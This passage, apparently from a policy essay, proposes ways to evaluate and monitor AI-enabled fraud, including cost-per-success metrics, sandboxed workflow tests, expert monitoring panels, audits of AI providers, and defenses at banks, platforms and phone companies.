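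Evaluators would need consenting participants, play money and isolated networks. People who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than real victims, or less careful because their own savings aren't at risk. The results would therefore be better for comparing methods than for predicting losses.

The most useful single result might be the cost per completed task:

**Cost per completed task = (A + H + F) / p**

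Here A is the computing cost of an attempt, H is the cost of the human labor it still needs, F is the average cost of anything it uses up, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an AI romance chat costs $2 in computing and $3 in supervision, and has a one-in-ten chance of losing an account worth $80. Each attempt then costs $13. If 1 target in 20 agrees to a deposit, each success costs $260. Free computing would reduce that only to $220, while halving account bans would reduce it to $180. A test of conversation quality alone would not reveal this difference. Evaluators should repeat the calculation as AI prices fall.

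A second useful measure is how many human hours AI replaces. Evaluators could record how much of a person's time each completed task still requires, including time spent checking and correcting the AI's work. If a task used to take ten hours and now takes one, the same worker can complete up to ten times as many. This measure would help evaluators distinguish between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them.

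Tests should also cover whole workflows, including the administration, cashing out and customer management that Hughes and colleagues consider a key barrier to growth. An evaluator could give an agent a month to answer customers' complaints, move play money through a mock bank and keep 20 fake accounts running on a simulated platform that bans suspicious users. An agent that writes excellent messages might still lose all its accounts in the first week. Google DeepMind (2025) says its stage-by-stage framework for hacking tests can help security experts decide which defenses to build first, and fraud tests could help banks do the same.

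### Better ways to watch for AI-driven crime

Lukosiute and colleagues propose that researchers track signs of AI use in a set of typical crimes, weighted by how much damage each does, rather than rely on total losses. These signs could include AI-written code in malware, changes in the workforce of fraud operations and shifts in the attacks that security products record. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then judge whether AI had pushed the damage past a set level, such as a 20% increase in one type of crime.

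Weighting by damage would keep the panel from focusing on crimes just because AI reached them early. Investment fraud would count far more than search spam. But if the members all relied on the same security companies' reports, their agreement would mean little. To guard against this, they could publish forecasts of measures such as the price of hacked access or the number of victims per scam worker, and check them a year later.

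AI companies hold some of the best evidence because they can see how scammers use their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors cover fraud along with cyberattacks and weapons. An auditor could check how many scam accounts a company finds, how long they operate before the company bans them, and whether the scammers return. The company could share these results without revealing its detection methods to criminals. However, the results would not cover scammers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

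### Defenses outside the model

For fraud, better defenses at banks, online platforms and phone companies may prevent more harm than any test of a model. In the worked example, perfect safeguards on every AI model would save at most the $10 billion that AI adds, while banks, platforms and phone companies can act against the whole $210 billion. Preventing 5% of that total would save $10.5 billion, slightly more than AI adds. Their defenses also work regardless of which model a scammer uses.

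Banks could delay large first payments to new recipients, platforms could limit how many strangers a new account may contact, and phone companies could look for people who register SIM cards in bulk. Banks have an especially large role because bank and credit card fraud accounted for $38 of the $49 lost per adult in the American survey behind GovAI's estimate.

These defenses have drawbacks too. If 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's check catches 80% of those but wrongly stops 1% of honest payments, the bank would stop about 125 honest payments for every fraud it caught. Scammers will also look for the banks and platforms with the weakest checks.

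AI may also strengthen defenses unevenly. Lukosiute and colleagues note that most cybersecurity spending comes from large companies and rich countries. Small businesses, hospitals, underfunded public agencies and poorer countries may benefit less, so losses could rise even while defenses improve on average. Evaluators could account for this by testing AI against the outdated systems and basic checks that these organizations use.
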